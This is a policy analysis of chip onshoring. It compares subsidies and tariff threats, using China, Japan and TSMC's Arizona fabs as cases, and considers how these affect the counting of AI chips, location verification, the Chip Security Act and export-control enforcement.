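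From 2009 to 2017, Chinese chip companies received direct subsidies worth 1.3% to 4.1% of their sales, several times the Japanese share in the VLSI years. But Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support today isn't unusual compared with other countries' when adjusted for the size of its market.

China hoped to meet 40% of its own chip needs by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. But according to older figures that Goldberg and colleagues cite, it had only 7% of the world market for chip manufacturing, none of it at the leading edge, and about 1% of the market for chipmaking tools.

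China has made progress since then, even though its companies can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that other leading chipmakers use. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its profit more than doubled from a year earlier. SMIC's revenue is still small for the industry. Samsung's estimated revenue from high-bandwidth memory alone was more than twice as large.

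About 91% of SMIC's revenue came from customers in China. The company attributed some of its growth to demand for AI-related chips, but the ones it named were power chips, specialty memory and controllers, which work alongside AI processors. So its results aren't evidence that China can make large numbers of the processors themselves. They also don't show how much the subsidies achieved, because American export controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to order from Chinese chipmakers.

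The Chinese state is still investing in chips. The Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June 2026, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). In July 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reported that the state insurer China Life was preparing a $737 million chip fund. The government's plan for electronics manufacturing through 2030 gives first priority to breakthroughs across the whole chip supply chain, according to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

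### Subsidies and foreign technology

Goldberg and colleagues identified 58 government policies for the chip industry in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. The main form of support was subsidies, including grants, tax breaks, loans and share purchases.

Governments had mostly given up chip tariffs by then, so this doesn't show that subsidies work better than tariffs. Under a 1997 trade agreement, the major chip-producing economies eliminated tariffs on many high-tech products, and China and Taiwan committed to low tariffs when they joined the World Trade Organization a few years later. Japan and South Korea had used import protection earlier, when their industries were young.

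Goldberg and colleagues also found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies in the Cold War, and American companies were willing to license their technology to them. China used many of the same policies with less access to foreign technology, and it hasn't reached the leading edge. This comparison is based on industry histories, so it can't establish how much of the difference is due to access to foreign technology. China also had a weaker bargaining position than its neighbors and was trying to catch up with a more complex industry.

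The American chip industry also relied on government orders at the start. The military bought 72% of integrated circuits made in 1965 and required its contractors to share technology with one another. Its orders gave companies the experience they needed to mass-produce chips for other customers, and a purchase guarantee might help a new fab in a similar way today.

### Regaining an industry

These histories are better evidence about catching up than about recovering lost capacity. South Korea and Taiwan began with low wages, which the United States can't offer. All four countries used several tools together, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a tariff or a subsidy. The four cases are also well known partly because three of the countries succeeded, while countries that tried similar policies and failed get less attention.

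The finding about foreign technology probably does apply to the United States. The country still leads in chip design, but TSMC and Samsung have much of the manufacturing knowledge it would need. If it wants leading-edge fabs soon, it has to either persuade those companies to bring that knowledge to America or help Intel catch up.

Japan is the closest comparison to the United States, because it is a rich country that lost most of its chip industry and is paying to rebuild it. Its share of world chip sales had fallen below 10% by 2023. From 2021 to 2023, the government set aside 3.9 trillion yen ($27 billion), or 0.71% of one year's GDP. The same share of American GDP would be about $200 billion, five times the CHIPS Act's fund for chip factories, though the United States also supports factories through a tax credit.

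Japan used part of the money to bring in TSMC. The government promised up to 476 billion yen (about $3.5 billion) toward an $8.6 billion fab in Kumamoto, which TSMC owns jointly with Sony and the car parts maker Denso. In return, the owners agreed to keep producing in Japan and to give Japanese customers priority during shortages. Construction began in April 2022, and the fab opened in February 2024. But the fab makes mature chips, mostly for cars and industrial equipment, and weak demand has since slowed its expansion.

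The government is also funding Rapidus, a new Japanese company that plans to start with 2 nm, one of the most advanced processes. By July 2025, the government had allocated it at least 1.72 trillion yen ($11.4 billion), while private companies had invested little. The project could cost up to 5 trillion yen, and Rapidus hopes to begin mass production in 2027. Kumamoto shows that a subsidy can quickly bring an experienced foreign chipmaker to a rich country. Creating a new chipmaker is much harder, and Rapidus will test whether subsidies can do it.

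## TSMC's Arizona factories under both tools

Japan brought TSMC to Kumamoto with subsidies and no tariff threat. In Phoenix, Arizona, the US government has used both tools, offering TSMC grants and a tax credit since 2022 and also threatening tariffs since 2025.

TSMC had reason to be wary of building in the United States. In 1996, it set up a fab called WaferTech in Washington State with three of its customers, without subsidies or political pressure. Making chips there cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later called it "a wasteful and ultimately futile exercise" (Peng 2025, *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash*).

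### How the pledge grew

| Date | What TSMC announced | Running total | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | One fab | $12 billion | No chip subsidy law, no chip tariff |
| December 2022 | Second fab | $40 billion | CHIPS Act, four months old, with a 25% tax credit |
| April 2024 | Third fab | Over $65 billion | Preliminary award of $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans |
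| March 2025 | Three more fabs, two packaging plants, a research center | $165 billion | Threats of chip tariffs up to 100%; grants and credit still in place |
| January 2026 | Earlier opening for the second fab | $165 billion | Narrow 25% tariff, trade deal with Taiwan, 35% credit |
| July 2026 | At least four more fabs and packaging plants | $265 billion | Same, with a broader tariff under discussion |
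| December 4, 2026 | Groundbreaking for the fifth fab | $265 billion | Credit deadline 27 days away; Trump mentions tariffs of up to 300% |

TSMC announced its initial investment of $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*) two years before the CHIPS Act. In the announcement, TSMC mentioned a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona, so it already expected some help.

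In March 2025, President Trump announced TSMC's next $100 billion at the White House alongside the company's head (Tang and Price, *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S*, 2025). The $250 billion that Taiwanese companies promised in the US–Taiwan deal of January 2026 included the $100 billion that TSMC had already committed, according to Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026).

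At the groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the new total at $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026), published by Fox Business, repeated the $365 billion figure. Later that day, a TSMC spokesperson said Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, and the company told Reuters that its official investment "remains US$265 billion" (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). A White House official still insisted on $365 billion. TSMC's figure is correct, because the money is TSMC's and its pledges of $65 billion, $100 billion and $100 billion add up to $265 billion.

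### What exists in Phoenix

The $265 billion is meant to pay for twelve fabs and packaging plants and a research center. One fab is running.

| Plant | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | Building finished, equipment going in, volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Under construction, equipment due from September 2027 |
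| Fourth fab | Site preparation |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on December 4 |
| First packaging plant | Early construction work, opening planned by 2029 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) is the source for the dates of the third and fourth fabs. It also reports that the first fab now adds to TSMC's profits. As far as TSMC has announced, the other six plants are still only planned.

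It is much harder to find out how much of the $265 billion TSMC has spent. Wei gave no figure in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and when analysts asked for a schedule, he said it would depend on the market and customer demand. But the company's overall budget limits the pace. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on all its factories worldwide in 2026, and at that rate $265 billion is more than four years of its total investment. If a third of the budget went to Arizona each year, the project would take about 13 years. Wei also attributed part of the latest budget increase to higher equipment prices, so a larger pledge in dollars doesn't always mean more chips.

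TSMC didn't report Arizona's wafer output in the July call either, or the share of it that goes into AI chips. Reuters names Apple and NVIDIA as customers, so the fab makes phone or computer chips as well as AI processors. High-performance computing, which includes both AI processors and ordinary computer chips, made up 68% of TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the share in Arizona may be different.

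Even a small share would amount to many AI chips. Each NVIDIA GB300-generation processor uses two pieces of silicon, each of about 800 square millimeters. A standard wafer has room for about 65 such pieces, so it yields about 26 processors if 80% of the pieces work. TSMC's 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month. At that volume, the fab would produce about 52,000 AI processors a month if a tenth of its wafers carried them, and about 260,000 if half did.

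These processors still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, because TSMC has no packaging plant open in the United States. Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from EMIB-T, a packaging technique that Intel developed. Intel has a packaging plant in New Mexico, so it could in principle package Phoenix wafers without sending them abroad.

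TSMC also makes its newest chips in Taiwan. In the third quarter of 2026, 33% of its wafer revenue came from 3 nm chips and 8% from 2 nm chips, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October earnings call. The Phoenix fab makes neither, and TSMC won't produce 3 nm chips in the United States until the second fab opens in 2027. By then, its Taiwanese fabs will have been making 2 nm chips for well over a year.

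### Customers and the AI boom

TSMC and the US government explain the investment differently, even in the same press release. The US Department of Commerce called July's $100 billion a result of the trade deal with Taiwan. Wei thanked the administration in the release but said the money was for "strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". Both have reasons to say this, since officials want credit for the factories and a company that admitted giving in to tariff threats would invite more of them.

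Peng, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, mostly sides with TSMC. Peng argues in the *World Trade Review* that tariffs can influence where a chipmaker builds but may not have been decisive for the March 2025 pledge. Nearly all of TSMC's major customers are American, and they want it to make chips outside Taiwan in case a crisis there cuts off their supply. TSMC also depends on American suppliers of equipment and materials, and a research center in Arizona would bring it closer to leading universities.

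Peng's best evidence is that TSMC turned down Qatar and other Middle Eastern countries, which offered generous incentives but had no major customers. That is a good reason to doubt that money alone can attract a leading-edge fab. It is weaker evidence about tariffs, because no Middle Eastern government could threaten to tax TSMC's sales in the company's largest market.

Events since Peng's article support the idea that demand plays a role. In January 2026, TSMC moved the opening of its second Phoenix fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, and Focus Taiwan reported that American clients had urged it to speed up. The company now expects revenue to grow about 44% in 2026, and it sends its own teams to American data centers to check construction and power supply before it adds capacity.

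But strong demand explains the number of new fabs better than their location, since a company that only wanted to make as many chips as possible would build all its fabs where production costs least. In October, Wei said that TSMC would build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The company expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly two percentage points in 2026. On revenue of about $176 billion, that is roughly $3.5 billion a year. TSMC expects the effect to grow to three or four points as more American fabs open.

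Customers may be willing to pay more for American chips, or TSMC may fear losing their orders to Intel. Wei told analysts that he always considers competitors when he plans capacity. In October, he said TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, because it didn't want to leave business to others.

Government policy can also prompt a customer's request. If NVIDIA and Apple expect to pay a tariff on chips from Taiwan, they have a reason to ask TSMC for chips from Phoenix. TSMC could then truthfully say that its customers asked for the fabs, even if they asked because of the tariff threat.

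### The best case for tariff threats

TSMC's Arizona pledge grew by $53 billion from 2020 to 2024, then by $200 billion from March 2025 to July 2026, while Trump was threatening chip tariffs. TSMC got no new grant for the March 2025 pledge, and the day after the White House announcement, Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act. At the announcement, Lutnick said TSMC was investing to "avoid the tariffs".

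The US–Taiwan deal added a more specific reward, because its duty-free quotas grow with the American capacity a company plans. That would give TSMC a reason to announce many fabs early and without a schedule, as it did in July. The tariff threat can work without being certain, because in Zhuo and Tiew's Fab 14 simulation, avoiding a 10% tariff was worth far more to TSMC than the extra cost of an American site.

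The weak point of this argument is that the March 2025 pledge came only six weeks after Trump took office. Wei says TSMC needs more than five years to develop a technology, prepare capacity and reach high-volume production, and plans with its customers years in advance. So TSMC may have planned much of the expansion before the threats, in which case the threats mostly affected when and how it announced the plan. Or it may have pledged money for factories it hadn't yet planned, in which case the pledge is weak evidence that it will build them.

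The AI boom also took off in the same years, so it's unclear whether the boom or Trump's tariff threats made the pledge grow faster. Before Trump returned to office, TSMC had already committed to the only three Phoenix fabs that are now running or well under construction. His threats can't be the reason those three exist, though they may have helped speed them up.

### The subsidies that remained

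There is a stronger case that the CHIPS Act led to the third fab, which TSMC announced in April 2024 on the same day as its preliminary award under the act. The $6.6 billion grant equaled about 10% of the planned $65 billion investment, and a 25% tax credit could have added as much as $16 billion.

The grant is now a minor factor, covering only 2.5% of TSMC's pledge, but the tax credit grows with the investment. If all of the $200 billion pledged since March 2025 qualified for the 35% rate, the credit would be worth $70 billion. In July, Wei remarked that TSMC also gets government support but doesn't announce it.

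The December 31 deadline for starting construction means that TSMC can't collect most of that $70 billion under current law. The deadline may explain why TSMC broke ground in December. The twelve plants cost an average of $22 billion each, and on a fab of that size the credit would be worth up to $7.7 billion, more than TSMC's CHIPS Act grant. Starting a month later could have cost the company that money. TSMC hasn't said that the deadline influenced its schedule, and it may have been ready to start anyway.

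TSMC's plans in Japan also suggest that tariff threats aren't necessary. It intends to make 3 nm chips at its second Japanese fab from 2028, and Japan has offered only subsidies. But TSMC has pledged far more to the United States than to Japan, so the comparison shows only that a government can attract one advanced fab with subsidies alone.

### Pressure on Taiwan and on TSMC

The Trump administration has also pressured Taiwan and TSMC in ways beyond chip tariffs. In March 2025, Trump complained that Taiwan had a near monopoly on chips. Peng thinks TSMC may have expanded in Arizona partly to reduce the risk of an American antitrust case, since officials would hesitate to act against a company that was creating jobs and supplying American firms. The administration was also pressing TSMC to partner with Intel, and TSMC may have preferred making a large investment of its own to sharing its technology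 with a competitor.

These motives complicate Peng's conclusion that tariffs may not have been decisive, because a company that builds fabs to avoid an antitrust case is still responding to a threat from the US government. If Peng is right about antitrust, the government's influence on TSMC was larger than the effect of tariffs alone.

The Taiwanese government's role is less clear. It signed the January 2026 deal on behalf of its companies, but TSMC had pledged the first $100 billion ten months earlier. If July's $100 billion also counts toward the deal, TSMC accounts for $200 billion of the promised $250 billion, leaving $50 billion for other companies. TSMC expects a significant share of its 2 nm capacity to be in the United States eventually, but Taiwan will remain its main production base, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the January earnings call.

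### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most likely account is that different causes mattered at different times. Expected government support and political pressure probably started the project, and subsidies helped expand it to three fabs. The AI boom made many more fabs worthwhile, while the tariff threat and the trade deal encouraged TSMC to promise to build a large share of them in Arizona. The evidence for this last step is the weakest because most of those fabs are still only planned.

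TSMC's internal capacity plans from before the November 2024 election would be the best evidence of how much the tariff threat mattered. If the plans already included six Phoenix fabs, the threat changed little except the announcement. If they included only three, the threat looks much more important, because AI demand was already strong when TSMC made them.

The end of the tax credit could provide another test of how much subsidies matter. If Congress doesn't extend the credit and TSMC builds its proposed Texas fabs anyway, subsidies mattered less than they seem to, at least during a boom. If TSMC shelves those fabs and starts more in Taiwan instead, subsidies mattered a great deal.

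A fall in AI demand would help show whether demand or government pressure is driving TSMC's American fabs. TSMC would have to delay some projects, and if it delayed those in Taiwan before those in Arizona, government pressure would be the more likely reason for the American fabs. Samsung would be a useful comparison because it faces the same tariff threat but its foundry has less AI business. What both companies spend on American fabs each quarter would be better evidence than the totals they announce at the White House.

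## Effects on the oversight of computing power

To oversee computing power, officials would first need a count of AI chips, then a record of who holds them and some knowledge of what they are used for. TSMC doesn't publish a count for its Phoenix fab. Having a fab in Arizona makes the count easier to check, but it helps little in tracking who holds the chips and almost not at all in learning how they are used.

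### Counting chips at the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why a government would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, hidden data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either by checking owners' reports or by monitoring fabs, and then keep track of them.

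To estimate how many processors a batch of wafers will yield, inspectors need to know what share of the silicon works. Suppose they see 10,000 wafers for GB300-generation processors leave a fab. Each wafer holds 65 pieces of silicon and each processor uses two, so the wafers yield 195,000 processors if 60% of the pieces work and about 292,000 if 90% do. The difference would fill almost five clusters of 20,000 processors.

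To count AI processors, inspectors would need the fab's test results, or they could count finished processors at the packaging plant. Until TSMC's Arizona packaging plant opens, Taiwan is the best place to count even the chips made in Phoenix. Inspectors could check their count against the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each processor model uses a fixed number of HBM stacks and three companies make nearly all of them.

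### American law already reaches most of the chain

The US government could count processors without American fabs, because Congress could require NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom to report how many they order, wherever TSMC makes them. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American design software or equipment, which gives officials some power over foundries in Taiwan and South Korea.

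Large cloud companies come under American law too. In October 2023, President Biden ordered reports on clusters with fast networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 NVIDIA H200s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the order showed such reporting was workable, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to cheat. The United States could bring back the requirement without building any new fabs.

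Officials could inspect a fab in the United States under American law, without asking Taiwan's government. Comparing TSMC's test records with NVIDIA's reports would add an independent check, and officials could also interview employees. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for checking claims about chip production.

How useful a foundry's records are depends on whom officials distrust. NVIDIA is a listed company, and its auditors would probably notice a large gap between its orders and its sales. The records would be more useful against an unknown customer that orders AI chips through a front company, because the foundry sees the design before it makes anything. But such a customer could order from Taiwan instead, where TSMC will keep most of its capacity.

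### Who holds the chips and what they do with them

A chip registry would work like car registration. The packaging plant would give each processor a number, and every new owner would have to report the purchase. The factory can supply only the first entry. TSMC knows that it made a processor for NVIDIA, and NVIDIA knows which server maker bought it, but the server maker's customer may rent it to someone else. Only a law that covers all of them can require the reports a registry would need.

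Information about how chips are used has to come from data centers. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what networking, so that they can bill for them. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it does worse when a customer spreads training over several providers. This monitoring works the same way whether the chips were made in Phoenix or Taiwan.

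### What a subsidy contract could require

A grant gives officials a contract with the company that runs the fab. The contract could require monthly reports on the AI chips made for each customer, or security audits of the plant. It is unclear whether any CHIPS award requires reports on AI chips or support for location checks.

The awards do give officials some information about output, because some installments depend on the company showing that it has produced a minimum number of chips. The company no longer has to show this after the last such milestone. The Commerce Department gave up this source of information on Intel when it dropped the company's remaining milestones, and its Intel shares don't entitle it to a list of each fab's customers.

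A contract with a foundry also has limits, because TSMC can report what it made but can't add a location check to NVIDIA's design or find out who bought the finished server. NVIDIA has no fab, so it has no factory grant to which officials could attach terms. Micron's award would be a better place for a reporting rule, because a list of the companies that buy its HBM would help officials check how many AI processors those companies make.

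The tax credit involves no contract, but Congress could make production reports a condition of extending it. Congress could also require reports from every chip designer, packaging plant and large data center, whether or not they receive public money, and those reports would be more complete.

### What importers declare

A tariff produces records because importers have to describe their goods to customs officials. *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, US Customs and Border Protection's guidance for the January 2026 tariff, covers three customs categories of computers and parts. Importers have to choose a code for each shipment in these categories.

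| Code | Goods | Duty | What the code reveals about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | Chips within the two performance bands, with no exemption | 25% | The importer claims no exempt use |
| 9903.79.02 | Goods outside the bands | None | Nothing |
| 9903.79.03 | Chips for US data centers | None | The chips are for a large AI data center |
| 9903.79.04 to 9903.79.09 | Chips for the other exempt uses, such as research | None | Which exempt use applies |

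The data center code is the most useful for oversight. It applies only to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. A traditional data center needs 5 to 10 megawatts, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If importers use the code correctly, customs officials can add up the covered chips bound for the largest AI sites.

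But the newest chips are outside the bands, so an importer can bring in GB300 servers under the second code without declaring what they are for. A large part of the imports that Hsiao counted probably came in that way. The use codes mostly track chips like the H200, which is at least a generation old.

Even for those chips, the records contain little detail. Under the guidance, importers don't have to give the data center's name or address. In his proclamation in the Federal Register, Trump let the commerce secretary decide whether importers need end-use certifications. The accounting firm EY (2026) advised companies in January to set up records for each exempt use in case certification became mandatory. Importers of farm machinery already face stricter rules. White & Case notes that they have to keep and submit documents showing the machinery's actual use to get the tariff exception for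 agriculture.

An importer who falsely declares an exempt use for a $30,000 chip saves $7,500 in tariffs, so some will be tempted to lie. But the lost revenue also gives customs officials a reason to check the declarations, which they wouldn't have if the declarations were only for statistics.

Counting machines in customs data can also give a misleading picture of computing power. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times. Imports of computing power almost certainly rose, because AI servers replaced much cheaper machines. Importers could instead declare each shipment's total processing performance, the speed measure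 that defines the two bands. They already need to know this figure roughly to choose between the first two codes, so the extra work would be small.

### Records that disappear as production moves home

Customs officials see only goods that cross the border. A processor made in Phoenix currently appears in customs records because it goes to Taiwan for packaging and then comes back. Once TSMC packages chips in Arizona and Foxconn puts them into servers in Houston, a processor can get from the fab to an American data center without any customs record. The tariff therefore loses its value for oversight if it succeeds in bringing production home. Onshoring also shrinks foreign records, including the South Korean export statistics that Bernstein used to estimate HBM sales.

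A tariff offset could replace some of the lost information. Under the deal with Taiwan, a company's duty-free quota depends on how much capacity it has in the United States, so officials will have to know that capacity and how much the company imports. They would need both numbers for as long as the tariff lasted, even after the fabs opened. The numbers wouldn't separate AI chips from others unless officials defined capacity that way. A tariff produces no records while it is only a threat, as the second phase currently is.

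### Location checks depend on the chip's design

A delay-based check can help to establish where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network could also cause it.

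The secret key is the main weakness. If a smuggler extracted it, a computer in Singapore could send the replies expected from a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. Inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting the chips immediately, but only where the owners or their governments let them in.

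TSMC builds the circuits that NVIDIA designs, so a chip that supports location checks when made in Taiwan can also support them when made in Arizona. Some of these checks need only new software. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on NVIDIA's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed.

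More ambitious mechanisms would also begin with the designer. One proposal that Ansari describes would put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each of which would stop working when its licensed allowance of computation ran out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the companies started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

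Factory location matters in one respect. A check of a chip's location is reliable only if the plant made the chip as designed and nobody copied its key on the way. American officials could audit this more easily in Phoenix than in Taiwan, and a subsidy contract could give them the right to do so.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Rules Committee's July version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods. Auditors could visit the buyer periodically, an American company could certify that it still controls the chips, or a server could check their location by pinging them. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods.

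The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which gives the department up to a year to require one of these methods. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This is a real gap, because a buyer who has sold its chips could borrow others for the day of the visit. The department could also choose audits over the other methods, so the law might never require anything stronger.

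The text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so the feasibility of chip tracking matters legally. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. The company does sell a tool called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, that customers use to monitor their chips and that could show what country the chips are in.

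*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators would add the Act to the annual defense bill along with two other bills on chip exports. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of early December 2026 the Act hasn't become law, but it probably will soon, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

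The Act wouldn't let the government switch chips off. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch or a block on use outside an approved area. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring advanced AI chips to have a license that is checked before they can connect.

Neither onshoring tool affects the Act much, because the Act applies only to chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. It does not cover a processor that stays in the United States, whether TSMC made it in Phoenix or in Taiwan. Even a strong version of the Act would therefore give officials no record of the many AI chips in American data centers.

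### If a tariff sends data centers abroad

The current tariff exempts data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report in August 2026 that a broader tariff could cover servers and end the exemption. Companies might respond by building data centers abroad, where American inspectors have no right of entry.

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June, tries to measure this risk. CCIA estimates that computing equipment makes up 78% of data center spending and that the United States imports 80% of it, so a 25% tariff on those imports would add 15.6% to the cost of a data center. CCIA assumes that builders would cancel, delay past 2030 or move abroad about a fifth of the spending planned for 2026 to 2030, or $450 billion.

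| Who is building | Share of planned spending | Share of their projects affected | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers that borrow, such as CoreWeave | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |

CCIA gives no source for the figures in the third column, and the total depends heavily on them. If the tariff affected 20% of the borrowers' projects instead of 40%, the total would fall from 20% to 14%, or about $315 billion. Borrowers could plausibly suffer most, since the extra cost could use up their expected profit. But CCIA is lobbying to keep the exemption and extend it to data centers below 100 megawatts, so it has a reason to choose high numbers. In October it raised its estimate from $90 billion to about $180 billion a year. The model's tax rate stayed at 15.6%, and most of the increase came from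 larger construction plans.

CCIA also feared that the US Trade Representative's new Section 301 duties would hit data centers. That risk has receded because the exclusion list covers IT equipment regardless of its use, as 안 reported in November.

The effect on oversight depends on how many chips would end up outside the United States, but CCIA's estimate doesn't separate projects that move abroad from those that companies cancel or delay. If a quarter of the affected spending moved abroad, about 5% of planned construction would move. More chips could end up abroad during a shortage, because a foreign buyer might take the processors that a canceled American project had ordered.

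American officials could still track some of the chips installed abroad. If Microsoft built in Ireland instead of Virginia, Congress could still require it to report its chips there. The Chip Security Act could even give officials better location data on the Irish chips than on the Virginian ones. But officials would lose physical access, and they would lose more if a foreign company owned the data center. CCIA lists Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as likely alternatives to the United States, and American officials could expect much easier cooperation from Canada than from some Gulf states.

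Subsidies for fabs don't create this risk. They lower chipmakers' costs without raising the price of imported servers, so they give companies no reason to move data centers out of the country.

### Few fabs or many

Ansari argues that governments can build oversight into AI chips only while a few companies make them, and that the time to do so is running out. If other chipmakers catch up before the mechanisms are ready, buyers who don't want monitored chips can get unmonitored ones. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart argue that if a few countries hold most AI chips, an international agreement needs the cooperation of fewer governments.

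Onshoring puts fabs in a new place, which seems harmful on this view, but TSMC's Phoenix fabs don't add a chipmaker, and an inspector could compare their records with those of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. They don't add a government to the negotiations either, because an AI agreement without the United States, which has so many of the data centers, would be nearly useless. The harder cases are new chipmakers in other countries, such as Japan's Rapidus, or a Chinese company that reaches the leading edge. Each would add a company to inspect, and a Chinese one would be beyond the reach of American law.

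Tariffs and subsidies can both increase the number of chipmakers if many governments use them. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, a trade war left more chipmakers than free trade did. Subsidies can have the same effect when each government backs its own chipmaker. An American tariff or subsidy that mainly attracts TSMC and Samsung adds no companies.

American fabs would give the US government more information about its own chips, but they could still make an agreement harder for other countries to verify. If the United States and China agreed today to limit their stocks of AI chips, Chinese officials could compare American reports with Taiwan's and South Korea's export statistics. If the United States made, packaged and installed the chips at home, there would be no such statistics, and China would have to trust American figures or send inspectors to Arizona.

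A subsidy contract could deal with part of this problem in advance by requiring the company to admit international inspectors if the United States signs an agreement that calls for them. Officials could add the same condition to a tariff offset, though it would bind the company only as long as the relief was worth having. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own fabs, and the United States cannot secure that through a tariff or subsidy.

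## Effects on the enforcement of export controls

Counting AI chips helps enforce export controls only if officials can also keep the chips from restricted buyers, most of whom are in China. American rules already cover most advanced AI chips made abroad, but onshoring can still affect enforcement through subsidy conditions, license terms, relations with allies and access to the fabs.

### The controls in December 2026

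The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, closed a large gap in them on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them from a data center in another country. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a license to send AI chips to a data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries.

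"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the speed measure that also defines the tariff's bands. NVIDIA's H200 scores about 15,800, so a data center reaches the threshold with about 760 of them. Biden's revoked reporting order applied only to clusters equivalent to about 50,000 H200s or more.

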